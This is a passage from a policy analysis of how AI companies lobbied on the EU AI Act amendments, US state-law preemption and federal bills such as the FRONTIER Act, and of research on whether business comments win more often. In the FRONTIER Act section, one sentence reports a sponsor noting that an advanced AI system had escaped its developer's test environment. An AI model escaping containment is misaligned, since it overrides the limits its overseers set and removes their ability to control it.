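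Lawmakers kept the extension of the sensitive-data permission to all systems, but tightened the test by restoring the word "strictly" before "necessary". For systems outside the high-risk category, they also limited the permission to cases where bias is likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or cause illegal discrimination.

So two of the three industry requests survived at least in part, and the third failed except for the shorter form. Counting each quoted company or association separately gives a similar result. Of the seven requests, Google's and the Information Technology Industry Council's succeeded in substance, the three for a delay succeeded in part, and the two on registration failed. If partial successes count as half, preference attainment is 50%. The Commission's proposal would have scored at least 64% on the same measure, because it also met Dot Europe's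 request in full.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act regulates too much and judged the changes "more cosmetic than real". The campaigners had called the proposal an "unprecedented attack on digital rights", but they were writing about the whole package, including its changes to data-protection law, before lawmakers had amended the AI part. That explains some of the difference between their view and Raposo's. They also disagree about the delay, which Raposo thinks solved nothing and the campaigners thought would leave risky systems on the market.

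### What the count leaves out

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl chose which passages to compare, so the 50% figure doesn't estimate how often industry succeeds. They were looking for matches between industry's papers and the proposal, so they had no reason to list requests the Commission had ignored. They also wrote to persuade Parliament to reject the package. Their quotations are useful because anyone can check them against the originals, but estimating a success rate would require a full set of submissions, such as the responses to the EU's 2020 consultation on AI that academics have analyzed.

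One of their examples outside the AI Act shows how loose a match can be. In August 2025 Google sent the German government a redline of the EU's main data-protection law. It would have let companies refuse a person's request for their own data if answering took "a disproportionate effort". The Commission instead proposed letting them refuse when the person "abuses" the right. Both changes would help companies turn down requests, but only Google's would let them refuse an honest request because it took too much effort to answer.

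The campaigners say the digital industry spends €151 million a year on EU lobbying, up from €113 million in 2023. The total covers every digital law, but it helps explain how industry could write detailed papers on so many provisions at once. The campaigners also counted 38 meetings in the current parliamentary term between Meta and members of three right-wing groups, which they call far-right, up from one in the whole previous term. They say the Omnibus was a main topic of those meetings. Parliament still approved a text that kept the registration duty.

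The comparison dates from January 2026, so it also misses lawmakers' later additions, some of which helped industry. Parliament and the Council took machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and told the Commission to put equivalent rules into the separate law on machine safety. They also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that AI used only for convenience or efficiency in a product doesn't count unless its failure would endanger people or property. Neither change was in the Commission's proposal. Industry papers may well be the source of both changes, but a count based on the January comparison would miss them. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks the 2026 amendments in the text of the Act and is a better starting point.

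Other additions made the law stricter. The Commission had wanted to replace companies' duty to train their staff in using AI with a duty on governments to encourage training. The final text keeps a duty on companies, though a weaker one than in 2024. Lawmakers also banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban applies from December 2, 2026. It also covers general image generators that can easily produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards.

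## What did companies ask of the federal government, and what did they get?

Several of the largest AI companies asked the federal government to override state AI laws, but as of early December 2026 Congress had not done so. They did better with the White House, which adopted many of their smaller requests in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 and ordered its lawyers to challenge state AI laws in December 2025. The main House bill of 2026 would override California's and New York's laws on advanced models but would also restore duties that both states had cut.

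### Why a company might prefer one federal law

Federal preemption can set a floor, which lets states pass stricter rules, or a ceiling, which stops them. Companies that ask for preemption want a ceiling.

The companies' usual argument is the cost of complying with many different state laws. Sam Altman of OpenAI warned in 2025 that a patchwork of state rules "would probably be a real mess", according to *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, an article in the AI newsletter Obsolete. The article found little evidence of direct conflicts, where one state requires what another forbids. When its writer asked for examples, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation. Those differences still cost money because lawyers have to check each definition.

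A company that faces several rules will typically follow the strictest one everywhere. A developer with a single procedure for reporting safety incidents has to design it for New York's 72-hour deadline, so the 15-day deadline that companies got in California helps it little. One strict state can therefore remove most of the value of amendments won in the other 49, and any legislature can reopen the question the next year. A federal ceiling on state requirements would protect all of those amendments.

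Companies also prefer Congress because it often passes nothing. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, pointed out that California enacted a data-privacy law in 2018 despite warnings about a patchwork of state laws, and that Congress still hadn't passed a national one six years later. He said the companies asking for federal rules were the same ones "making it impossible for Congress". Wiener has spent years fighting these companies, but the history of privacy law supports him.

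### The comments on the AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the National Science Foundation published a request for information on a national AI Action Plan. The table shows what eight commenters wanted done about state laws.

| Commenter | Request on state AI laws |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Override them, with a national framework that is "purely voluntary" |
| Google | Override them, with one national framework for the most advanced models |
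| Meta | Override those that conflict with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda" |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Override state restrictions on developing models |
| TechNet | A moratorium on state laws about developing advanced models until national standards exist |
| Amazon | Complained of a "growing patchwork"; accounts differ on whether it asked for an override |
| Microsoft | No override requested, but complained that differing rules divert money to compliance |
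| Anthropic | None |

Sources disagree about whether Amazon asked for preemption. Obsolete found that it stopped short of doing so, while *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a paper by Dinesh, a Georgetown University student, counts it as a supporter. In the words the paper quotes, Amazon only complains about a patchwork, so Obsolete's reading seems safer. Anthropic did not ask for a moratorium itself, but it belonged to TechNet, a trade association that did. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon were also members.

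In their comments, OpenAI and Google asked the government to protect the training of AI models on copyrighted work. Google also argued that a developer often can't see or control how others use its model and so should not be responsible when they misuse it.

The next table compares the companies' main requests with the plan the White House published in July. Most of the matches come from Dinesh's paper.

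| Request | Who made it | The July 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz; TechNet wanted a pause | No override, but less federal AI money for states with "burdensome" rules |
| Protect training on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google | Nothing |
| Limit developers' liability for misuse | Google | No shield, but a review of past Federal Trade Commission cases for theories of liability that burden AI |
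| Support open models | Meta | Adopted as a goal |
| Speed up permits for data centers | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Adopted |
| Help test models for national-security risks | Amazon, Anthropic | Adopted |
| Loosen export controls | Google, OpenAI, Meta | Refused; the plan called for stricter enforcement |

Companies did best on requests that were easy for the administration to grant and matched what it already wanted. They lost on export controls, where national-security officials wanted the opposite. The plan did not address copyright, although President Trump sided with the companies in his speech presenting the plan.

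The Administrative Procedure Act's requirement that agencies consider comments does not extend to a request for information, so it does not support Dinesh's conclusion that the similarities can't be coincidence. The paper's evidence on specific wording is better. Meta had asked for a nationwide permit for data centers and faster permits under one section of the Clean Water Act, and the plan proposed exploring a nationwide permit under that section. OpenAI had asked for data-center exemptions from a federal environmental-review law, and the plan included some.

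The case that Meta was behind the support for open models is weaker. Dinesh relies on the fact that no other leading AI company raised the subject, but compares only seven companies, leaving out Andreessen Horowitz and thousands of other commenters. Officials may have favored open models anyway.

Dinesh also describes the funding provision as "functionally enacting federal preemption", which overstates its effect. A state that lost federal money would still have its law, and the plan only made recommendations and changed no state's law when it came out.

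### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, while the White House was writing its plan, House Republicans went much further and passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have banned state regulation of AI for ten years.

Obsolete traces the idea of pausing state AI laws to a May 2024 blog post by Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank funded partly by Google and Amazon. The House version went further than most of the companies' written requests. Google had wanted a national framework in place of state laws, and TechNet had wanted a pause only until national standards existed. The House bill set no standards, so nothing would have replaced the state laws for a decade. Congress had taken a similar but much smaller step in 1998, when it stopped states from taxing internet access without creating a federal tax, so Obsolete slightly overstates the case in saying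 that Congress had never really done this before.

Sources disagree about who was behind the moratorium. An anonymous lobbyist told Obsolete that the moratorium was a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz, and that the big companies all wanted it but were afraid of looking greedy. An anonymous consultant who advised the moratorium's opponents described it as a coordinated effort by companies already facing state bills. The Financial Times reported that a lobbyist for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta was pushing for it. Microsoft had not asked for preemption in its comments a few months earlier, so a researcher who relied on those comments would have misjudged what it was willing to support.

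Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly opposed the moratorium, calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He sympathized with the wish for simpler rules but objected that states would lose the power to act while there was still no national policy.

A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, but each provision must concern the budget, so Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to $500 million in new money for broadband. In the final version, a state that accepted any of this money and then regulated AI would also have risked its share of a $42.5 billion broadband fund. Montana's share of that fund was worth 22% of its state budget, and New York's 0.3%. The pressure not to regulate would have been strongest on small rural states, which were already less likely to regulate AI.

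Members of both parties opposed the provision. Forty state attorneys general signed a letter against it, and the consumer group Public Citizen counted more than 200 state laws that the provision would probably override. In a late attempt to compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, supporters shortened the ban to five years and exempted laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. The exemptions applied only to laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so courts would have had to decide whether the exemptions protected any laws.

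On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal after the compromise collapsed. But the vote showed that companies could not get preemption through Congress without offering something in return.

### The executive order

Cruz tried again in September 2025 with what he called a "light-touch" framework. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) describes a bill that would let companies apply for two-year waivers from some federal regulations, and a wider plan that included blocking "burdensome" state rules. That winter, Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill but dropped the idea after objections from state lawmakers, unions and parents, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from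 defense bill*.

President Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on December 11, 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws. The order also told White House officials to draft a federal law overriding state laws that conflicted with the administration's policy (Mitchell 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*).

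An executive order can't override state laws, so companies still had to comply with them unless Congress or a court overrode them. Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI despite it.

### The federal bills of 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the most detailed federal proposals of 2026. Their first, the Great American AI Act, was a discussion draft on which they invited comments in June 2026. It would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, labor and civil society groups. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft the best federal attempt so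 far but said Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and stronger federal powers.

On July 23, three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its preemption clause is narrower than the draft's. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The clause targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, a 2026 bill on advanced models.

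The bill would not override generally applicable laws, laws protecting minors, rules on how companies and people use AI, or states' rules for their own purchase and use of AI. Colorado's rewritten law on consequential decisions, Connecticut's on hiring tools and California's on children's chatbots would therefore probably survive. The sponsors clearly mean to override existing laws, but the word "new" could let a state argue that the bill doesn't affect a law already in force.

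Much of the bill resembles the state laws it would replace. Like SB 53, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and defines a catastrophe as 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It also has two exemptions that SB 53's opponents had won, for publicly available information and lawful federal activity.

In other places the bill is stricter than either state's law:

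- **Stolen models:** A theft of a model's weights would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody had been hurt. The developer in the earlier example, whose model hackers copied on a Monday, would have to report the theft.
- **Audits:** Large developers would need an independent audit every year, which California's legislators had dropped from SB 53. The very largest would also have to hire a government-licensed assessor to review their safety measures on a continuing basis.
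- **Penalties:** Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. A developer that was 30 days late with its audit could owe up to $30 million.
- **Emergency orders:** The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, subject to review in court.

The thresholds differ too. SB 53's full duties begin at $500 million in yearly revenue, while the FRONTIER Act's second tier covers companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A startup with $100 million in revenue that had spent $2 billion on AI would avoid most of SB 53 but face the federal audits. A company with $600 million in revenue and $500 million in spending would face SB 53's full duties but not the federal audits.

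A company that supported the FRONTIER Act would therefore get the single national rule it wanted, but it would also face audits and have to report incidents earlier. The moratorium would have required nothing of it. The 99–1 vote may partly explain the change, but events also mattered. Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor, noted that an advanced AI system had escaped its developer's test environment that same week.

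The public record can't settle which companies shaped the text, because members of Congress keep no docket of the comments they receive on a draft. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters, another sponsor, credited "input from researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" for improvements since June. He didn't mention companies, but a politician announcing a safety bill has little reason to credit them.

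Outsiders also could not compare company requests with the text of the Senate's competing bill, because neither was public. Cruz, Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, spent September 2026 negotiating a law that would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the law would also override state AI laws and let the government block the release of an unsafe model. The senators had not published a text, but *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reports that leading AI companies and advocacy groups were already giving staff feedback on it. OpenAI's Chris Lehane did publish a blog post that week urging "meaningful action over policy perfection", a call for speed that did not specify what the bill should say.

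Sources had told Gold that this was the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by September 29 and that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce anything before the November election. On October 7 Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released her own principles, as Roll Call reported in *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

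The FRONTIER Act had not moved much either. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House sent it to two committees the day it was introduced and had taken no further action by early September. Congress had enacted neither proposal by early December. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire and would have to be reintroduced.

### What lobbying counts leave out

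Using disclosure data, Dinesh found that Meta had spent $90.9 million on federal lobbying since 2020, Amazon $84.5 million, OpenAI $2.6 million and Anthropic $1.4 million. In 2024, Microsoft lobbied on 30 AI bills, Google on 22, OpenAI on nine and Anthropic on four.

Meta and Amazon lobby on many subjects besides AI, so their spending is a poor measure of how much they lobby on AI. Dinesh's total of 84 AI bills adds up the eight companies' lists, so a bill that five of them lobbied on counts five times. The paper also identifies AI bills by words such as "algorithms" in their titles. That method would miss the moratorium, the industry's most ambitious request, because it was inside a budget bill.

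Counting lobbyists instead of bills has similar limits. A lobbyist who spent one afternoon on AI can count the same as one who worked on it all year, and the number doesn't show what either achieved. Meta was the biggest spender in Dinesh's data, and an allied group bought advertising for the moratorium, but it still lost 99 to 1.

### How the threat of preemption affects the states

The threat of a federal override can affect a state bill even if Congress never acts. The consultant who spoke to Obsolete said the original aim was to make state lawmakers wonder whether their work would survive. A legislator has less reason to spend a session on a bill that Congress may cancel the next year.

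The threat of federal preemption also changes what companies will concede. If a company expects a state bill to cost it $10 million a year but thinks there is an even chance that Congress will void the law before it takes effect, the expected cost falls to $5 million a year, and the company has less reason to offer a compromise. But the bill is also worth less to its sponsors, who may then settle for a weaker text. The threat could therefore end negotiations or speed them up, depending on which side takes it more seriously.

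It has mostly failed as a deterrent. New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while Congress was still considering the moratorium, and Illinois's passed their own bill the following spring. The moratorium may have helped the RAISE Act. The consultant said its supporters had feared that New York's two US senators would press Governor Hochul for a veto, but by June neither had taken a position. By attaching the moratorium to Trump's budget bill, the industry had made it awkward for national Democrats to oppose any state AI law.

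The threat probably had more effect on the content of state laws, including New York's amended RAISE Act and Colorado's rewrite.

State laws also put pressure on companies to accept a federal one. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, told the White House and technology companies that they could have regulation from "17 states" or from Congress, according to Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026). If states stopped passing AI laws, companies would have much less reason to accept the audits and fines in the FRONTIER Act in exchange for preemption.

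## Do companies get their way more often than other commenters?

No study seems to measure whether companies win more of their requests on AI bills than other groups do. The closest evidence comes from federal agencies, where researchers have compared comments with final rules for almost thirty years and still disagree.

There are good reasons to expect companies to do better. *A Privileged Position?* (Binderkrantz, Christiansen and Pedersen, 2014) points out that business groups can give officials detailed technical knowledge of their sector, and that a country's economy depends on how business does. But it also describes the research on whether business has more influence as inconclusive. A single case can't settle the question, because one commenter's score has to be compared with others' scores. Anthropic's preference attainment on SB 1047 was 50%, but a consumer group might have scored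 30% or 70% on the same bill.

### Who brings regulators evidence about AI

In November 2026, Tran and colleagues published a study of what commenters submit to federal regulators. They searched the Federal Register, the government's daily record of rules and notices, for terms such as "frontier model" and "large language model". They kept 40 dockets from the 208 results, spread across 10 agencies. Each docket dealt mainly with AI and had led the agency to publish something in response, such as guidance or a report.

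These dockets contained 13,698 comments, but the team analyzed only 2,664. They left out comments shorter than two pages because earlier research suggested that short comments rarely contain much substance. That removed 10,452 comments, about 80% of them from individuals. They also removed copies from mass campaigns, such as nearly identical letters from an artist and a small-business owner objecting to copyright exceptions for AI companies. These exclusions make sense for a study of evidence, but they mean the results describe organizations and unusually persistent individuals rather than the public at large.

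Commenters cite their sources with links, footnotes or reference lists. The team wrote a separate prompt for each style and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extract every source along with the sentence that cited it. They checked the model's output against 101 comments they had marked by hand. It found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on the kind, and about 80% of what it extracted was right. They then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites.

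Businesses were the largest group, with 709 comments. The table shows how many sources the other groups cited compared with businesses, in comments of equal length. The last column applies the overall ratios to a comment of typical length.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources | Sources in a typical comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 2.5 |
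| Businesses | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.13* | 3.33 | 6.7 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 5.57 | 2.84* | 8.6 |
| Civil society groups | 2.32 | 3.39 | 2.20 | 9.3 |
| Universities | 2.40 | 8.16 | 1.19* | 9.6 |

\* Not reliably different from businesses.

These figures are rate ratios. The 2.32 for civil society groups means that they cite 2.32 times as many sources as businesses do in comments of the same length. In a typical comment, that is about nine sources for a civil society group and four for a business.

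Businesses mostly cited websites, with 83% fewer citations to research articles and 94% fewer to legal sources. Trade associations cited about as much research as the companies they often represent, but more than three times as many legal sources. Tran and colleagues suggest there may be a division of labor, in which firms write informally and their associations argue from law and government documents.

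The team concluded that public comments alone are probably not how companies overwhelm regulators with information. That is fair, but the team compared comments of equal length, and a company could also overwhelm regulators by writing more. In the team's model, a comment twice as long has about 2.4 times as many sources, so a business that wrote twice as much as a civil society group would cite about as many. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research in which organized interests submitted enormous comments, apparently to fill the record for a later lawsuit, while individuals mostly joined mass campaigns that contained little new information.

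The gap in research may also be smaller than it looks, because AI companies publish many of their technical reports on their own sites, and those reports would usually count as websites.

Tran and colleagues found no reliable difference between businesses and other commenters in how often they cited their own work. They had expected businesses to do so more, as an earlier study had found among food companies. More than half of the 779 commenters they checked cited themselves at least once, but 38 of them, including 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses and 9 universities, made 55% of all the self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, however, 64% of it had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. The team treats this difference as a lead for further study, which seems right because it rests on 117 citations.

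The team interprets businesses as "issue advocates", who narrow the options, and civil society groups as "honest brokers", who widen them. The second label is hard to justify because a group can cite thirty sources that all support the same policy, and the team did not record which policies each comment favored.

The study's main limitation is that it measures the evidence commenters supplied, not their influence. Tran and colleagues had no outcome to test, because many of the notices never led to a rule. Evidence probably does help, since 115 former Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulators said in a survey the study cites that they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But an agency could still ignore a change that a university supports with ten papers and grant an exemption to a company that cites nothing.

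### What studies of federal rules have found

Early research found little sign that business had more influence than anyone else. As examples, Tran and colleagues cite Golden's 1998 study of interest groups in rulemaking and a 2002 study of comments to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) came to the opposite conclusion after analyzing almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. Only business commenters influenced the content of the final rules, and their influence grew with their share of the comments. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, businesses sent more than 57% of the comments in the sample and public interest groups sent 6%.

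The link between business's share of comments and its influence has at least two possible explanations. An agency that hears from only one side may give way because it has few opposing arguments to consider. Or the rules that draw only business comments may be technical ones that nobody else cares about, so the agency loses nothing by agreeing with business. If the first explanation is right, the remedy is to get more groups to comment, but if the second is right, there may be little to fix.

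In Love's study of 854 federal rules, about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change in the binding text. Agencies were especially likely to cite and then reject well-resourced groups, so counting citations would overestimate how much those groups had won. About a decade ago, the Supreme Court gave agencies a further reason to cite comments they reject. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association*, it described responding to comments as a duty under the Administrative Procedure Act itself (Levin 2025).

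Love's result is compatible with Yackee and Yackee's, because business could still win more of the few requests that succeed even if agencies turn down most requests from everybody. Love's result also doesn't show that the comments caused the changes in the remaining third of cases, since the agency may have had other reasons to make them.

Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, help show how often an agency would have changed its text anyway. They studied 70,075 comments on 36 EPA rulemakings. They split the proposed rules into 12,243 single obligations, such as a deadline or a duty to report, instead of treating each rule as one outcome. They then recorded which obligations each comment addressed and what happened to those obligations in the final rule.

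The EPA revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the others. Most of the revisions were to obligations that no comment had addressed. So if a company asks for a change to a requirement and the requirement then changes, that alone is weak evidence of influence, because about half of requirements change anyway. Within a single rulemaking, the difference between heavily discussed obligations and the rest was too small to distinguish from chance. Opposition also made no clear difference, since the agency revised 62% of the obligations that somebody had opposed and 68% of those that somebody had supported.

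Fan and Yao argue that the inequality comes earlier, in who has the time and knowledge to work out which clause matters and say something specific about it. Their evidence for this is thin. They guessed from a comment's title whether it came from an organization, and under a stricter version of the test, organizations made up the majority on only 4 of 111 heavily discussed obligations. They also grouped companies with all other organizations, so their results don't show whether companies do better than, say, environmental groups.

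The study is more useful for its evidence about method. Fan and Yao first used software to judge, from the similarity of the wording, whether each change was merely editorial, and it classified 58 of 116 changes that way. They then read the same pairs of clauses themselves, asking whether a regulated company would have to behave differently, and found only 15 editorial changes. The software had missed almost half of the substantive changes, which is the same problem as with "able" and "sold", but in real rules.

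Researchers often measure influence by wording. Dwidar and Thomas (2024), for example, used plagiarism-detection software to measure how much of the language in interest groups' comments ended up in final rules. They note that officials often seek suggested wording and copy it verbatim.

Large numbers of comments don't seem to make up for a lack of detail. Tran and colleagues excluded mass campaigns partly because earlier work had found that these had little measurable influence on final rules. *Policy Influence*, a study of public pressure campaigns, uses a better test of influence than copied wording. It identifies the coalitions that lobbied on a random sample of rules, then records by hand whether each one got the outcome it wanted.

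### What groups told the European Commission in 2020

*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) examines what different groups want in the first place. It uses responses to a consultation that the European Commission held from February to June 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act. Of the 1,216 responses, the researchers dropped 460 that did not identify the sender, 132 from private citizens and 119 from outside the EU, which left 505.

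The Commission asked respondents to rate six worries about AI, such as discrimination and danger to safety, from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). It also asked how important six mandatory requirements were, including good training data, record-keeping and human oversight. The table shows the average scores the researchers' model predicts for each group.

| Group | Responses | Concern about AI | Support for strict rules |
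|---|---|---|---|
| Companies and business associations | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs and consumer groups | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, such as trade unions and public authorities | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Every group wanted binding rules, but businesses wanted them less. Technology companies seemed slightly less worried than other businesses, though they supported strict rules about as much. The gap between businesses and everyone else was wider in countries with stronger AI industries. A business based where the industry is strongest would score about 0.3 lower on both measures than one based where it is weakest.

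Tallberg and colleagues measured preferences, not influence. They chose the consultation partly because its numbered answers made it easy to compare hundreds of groups, but such answers can leave out a lot. Business's average of 4.18 suggests that it was nearly as keen on regulation as the NGOs. In their written answers, though, the Computer & Communications Industry Association's European branch warned that strict liability for AI would have "a chilling effect on innovation", and DigitalEurope asked the Commission to "avoid burdensome requirements". Five years later, both associations were asking for delays to the Act's high-risk rules.

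Comparing the scores with the finished Act wouldn't show who got their way, either, because nearly everyone had rated requirements like those in the Act as important. Companies fought hardest over which systems would count as high-risk, which the six questions about requirements didn't cover.

### Why agency results may not carry over to legislatures

Most of the evidence on which commenters get their way is about agencies, but AI bills go through legislatures. *Sidelining the Public*, by Bernstein, Staszewski and Wagner, compares how the two institutions deal with the public at the federal level. Congress now has no legal duty to consider relevant information or give reasons for its choices, and most lobbying there happens off the record. In the early republic, anyone could petition Congress, including women and enslaved people. Members read petitions aloud on the floor and had to respond.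 Congress ended the last of that process in 1946, the year the Administrative Procedure Act gave people a right to petition agencies instead.

Bernstein and colleagues want to strengthen agencies, so they have a reason to stress how poorly Congress does. But nobody disputes that agencies and legislators have different legal duties, and this affects the research. Love could trace comments because agencies cite them, which legislators don't have to do.

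Yackee and Yackee, Love, and Fan and Yao all studied finished agency rules, but most AI bills die, and when a bill dies, a company that opposed it gets what it wanted. None of the six bills that shared Workday's definition became law, so a study limited to enacted laws would have missed them all. Legislatures can also change a text many times, while an agency usually publishes one proposal and one final rule.

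It is hard to say whether these differences help companies. Legislators need campaign money and can grant a favor in private without justifying it, which an agency can't easily do. But they also need votes. The Senate voted 99–1 against the moratorium on state AI laws, opposing some of the richest companies in the world on a subject that parents and governors cared about. Companies may do best on obscure definitions and worst on anything that makes the news, but that is a guess.

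Even the results for agencies may not apply to all the AI dockets, because some that Tran and colleagues studied were only requests for information, and agencies have no duty to respond to comments on those.

### What a proper study of AI bills would need

A good study would start by choosing its bills without looking at how they turned out. It might take every AI bill that reached a committee in a few states in one year, including those that died. Researchers would then collect every letter on each bill, from all sides. This would be easier in states whose legislatures post letters online than in California.

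Next, they would break each letter into single requests, as Fan and Yao did with the EPA's obligations. "Delete the right to sue" would be one request and "raise the revenue threshold to $500 million" another. They would have to include requests that lawmakers refused, since otherwise every group would appear to win every time. They would also need to include requests to leave something alone. Much of what the labor and consumer coalition asked for in Colorado was to keep provisions that industry wanted to cut, and a study that counted only changes would miss those successes.

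Coders would then check each request against every later version of the bill and mark it as adopted, partly adopted or refused, with the date. They should not know who made each request, because a coder who expects companies to win will be more likely to mark a partly adopted request as adopted. The coding is feasible, since Fan and Yao's two coders disagreed on only 6 of 150 pairs of clauses, and the language model that matched comments to obligations agreed closely with human readers when they tested it. A model could do a similar first pass on letters about bills.

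The comparison should be between groups that wrote about the same bill. Suppose that lawmakers grant half of all requests on one bill, and only a tenth on another, whoever makes them. Companies make 80 requests on the first bill and 20 on the second, while consumer groups do the reverse:

| | Companies | Consumer groups |
|---|---|---|
| First bill | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 |
| Second bill | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
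| Total | 42% | 18% |

Lawmakers treated companies and other commenters exactly the same on each bill. Companies seem to do more than twice as well overall only because they wrote more about the bill that was easier to change. Fan and Yao ran into a milder version of this problem. Their clearest patterns across rulemakings faded once they compared obligations within the same rulemaking.

Colorado is probably the best place to try the method first. By December 2024 both industry and the coalition had sent the same task force written requests about the same law, and the text that replaced that law is public. But one law is not enough for a general answer, and the working group that produced the new draft met in private.

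No study of letters can avoid that last problem, because it can compare only what groups asked for on the record. A finding that companies and consumer groups do equally well in public letters would therefore be weak evidence of which does better overall.

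## When is company input expertise, and when is it capture?

Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 asked legislators to narrow the bill's whistleblower protection and to fix a testing rule that developers would have struggled to follow. A researcher who counts granted requests would treat the two alike, although the testing fix probably improved the bill and the whistleblower change would mainly have helped developers. Distinguishing expertise from capture requires a view of what the bill should achieve, as well as evidence that the company changed it.

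### The case for listening to companies

Defenders of company input make four claims, each partly true: developers know what is feasible, legislatures have few technical staff, unworkable rules help nobody, and rival companies correct one another.

Developers know things that outsiders can't easily find out, such as where a safety plan proves ambiguous in practice. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, call some industry participation "both inevitable and desirable" for this reason. But a company chooses which facts to share. For example, the trade associations' estimate of what AB 1064 would cost California rested on their very strong assumption about the bill's effects. Officials can still check a specific claim from an interested party. Anyone who read SB 1047 closely could see that Andreessen Horowitz had misunderstood the threshold for modified models.

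A company can know what is feasible without knowing how much risk the public should accept. For example, a developer is well placed to say whether it can report an incident within 72 hours, but it has no special insight into whether the state should hear about a stolen model before anyone gets hurt.

The shortage of technical staff is a reason to ask companies for help, but also makes their help dangerous. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, industry knows much more than officials do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. AI meets all three conditions. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that regulators find it hard not to defer to the firms they regulate, even when nobody is corrupt.

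Defenders of company input can reply that a legislature can't hire enough experts before the next vote, and that it would know even less if it refused advice. Nolan McCarty makes a stronger version of this argument, which Moss and Carpenter describe in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to a book of studies on capture. In complex fields, officials who care only about the public may still favor industry because they need its information, and the result can be better for the public than either banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. McCarty's argument is persuasive where only companies have the information. In the federal AI dockets, though, universities and civil society groups cited much more research than businesses did, so officials often have other sources.

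Companies are right to call a rule unworkable when it demands the impossible, but they often say "unworkable" when they mean "expensive". A useful test is whether the company offers another way to reach the same goal. Anthropic wanted SB 1047 to require detailed test plans before a model's release instead of before its training, which would still have given the public the benefit of the tests. Colorado's lawmakers, by contrast, removed the yearly impact assessments without replacing them with another check for bias. They did so before any company had to carry one out, so nobody learned whether the assessments were unworkable.

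Rivals sometimes expose one another's weak arguments, as Anthropic did when it disputed OpenAI's case for leaving advanced AI to the federal government. But companies have little reason to correct a claim that helps all of them. Anthropic asked for weaker whistleblower protections in SB 1047, while Google, Microsoft and Meta said little about them.

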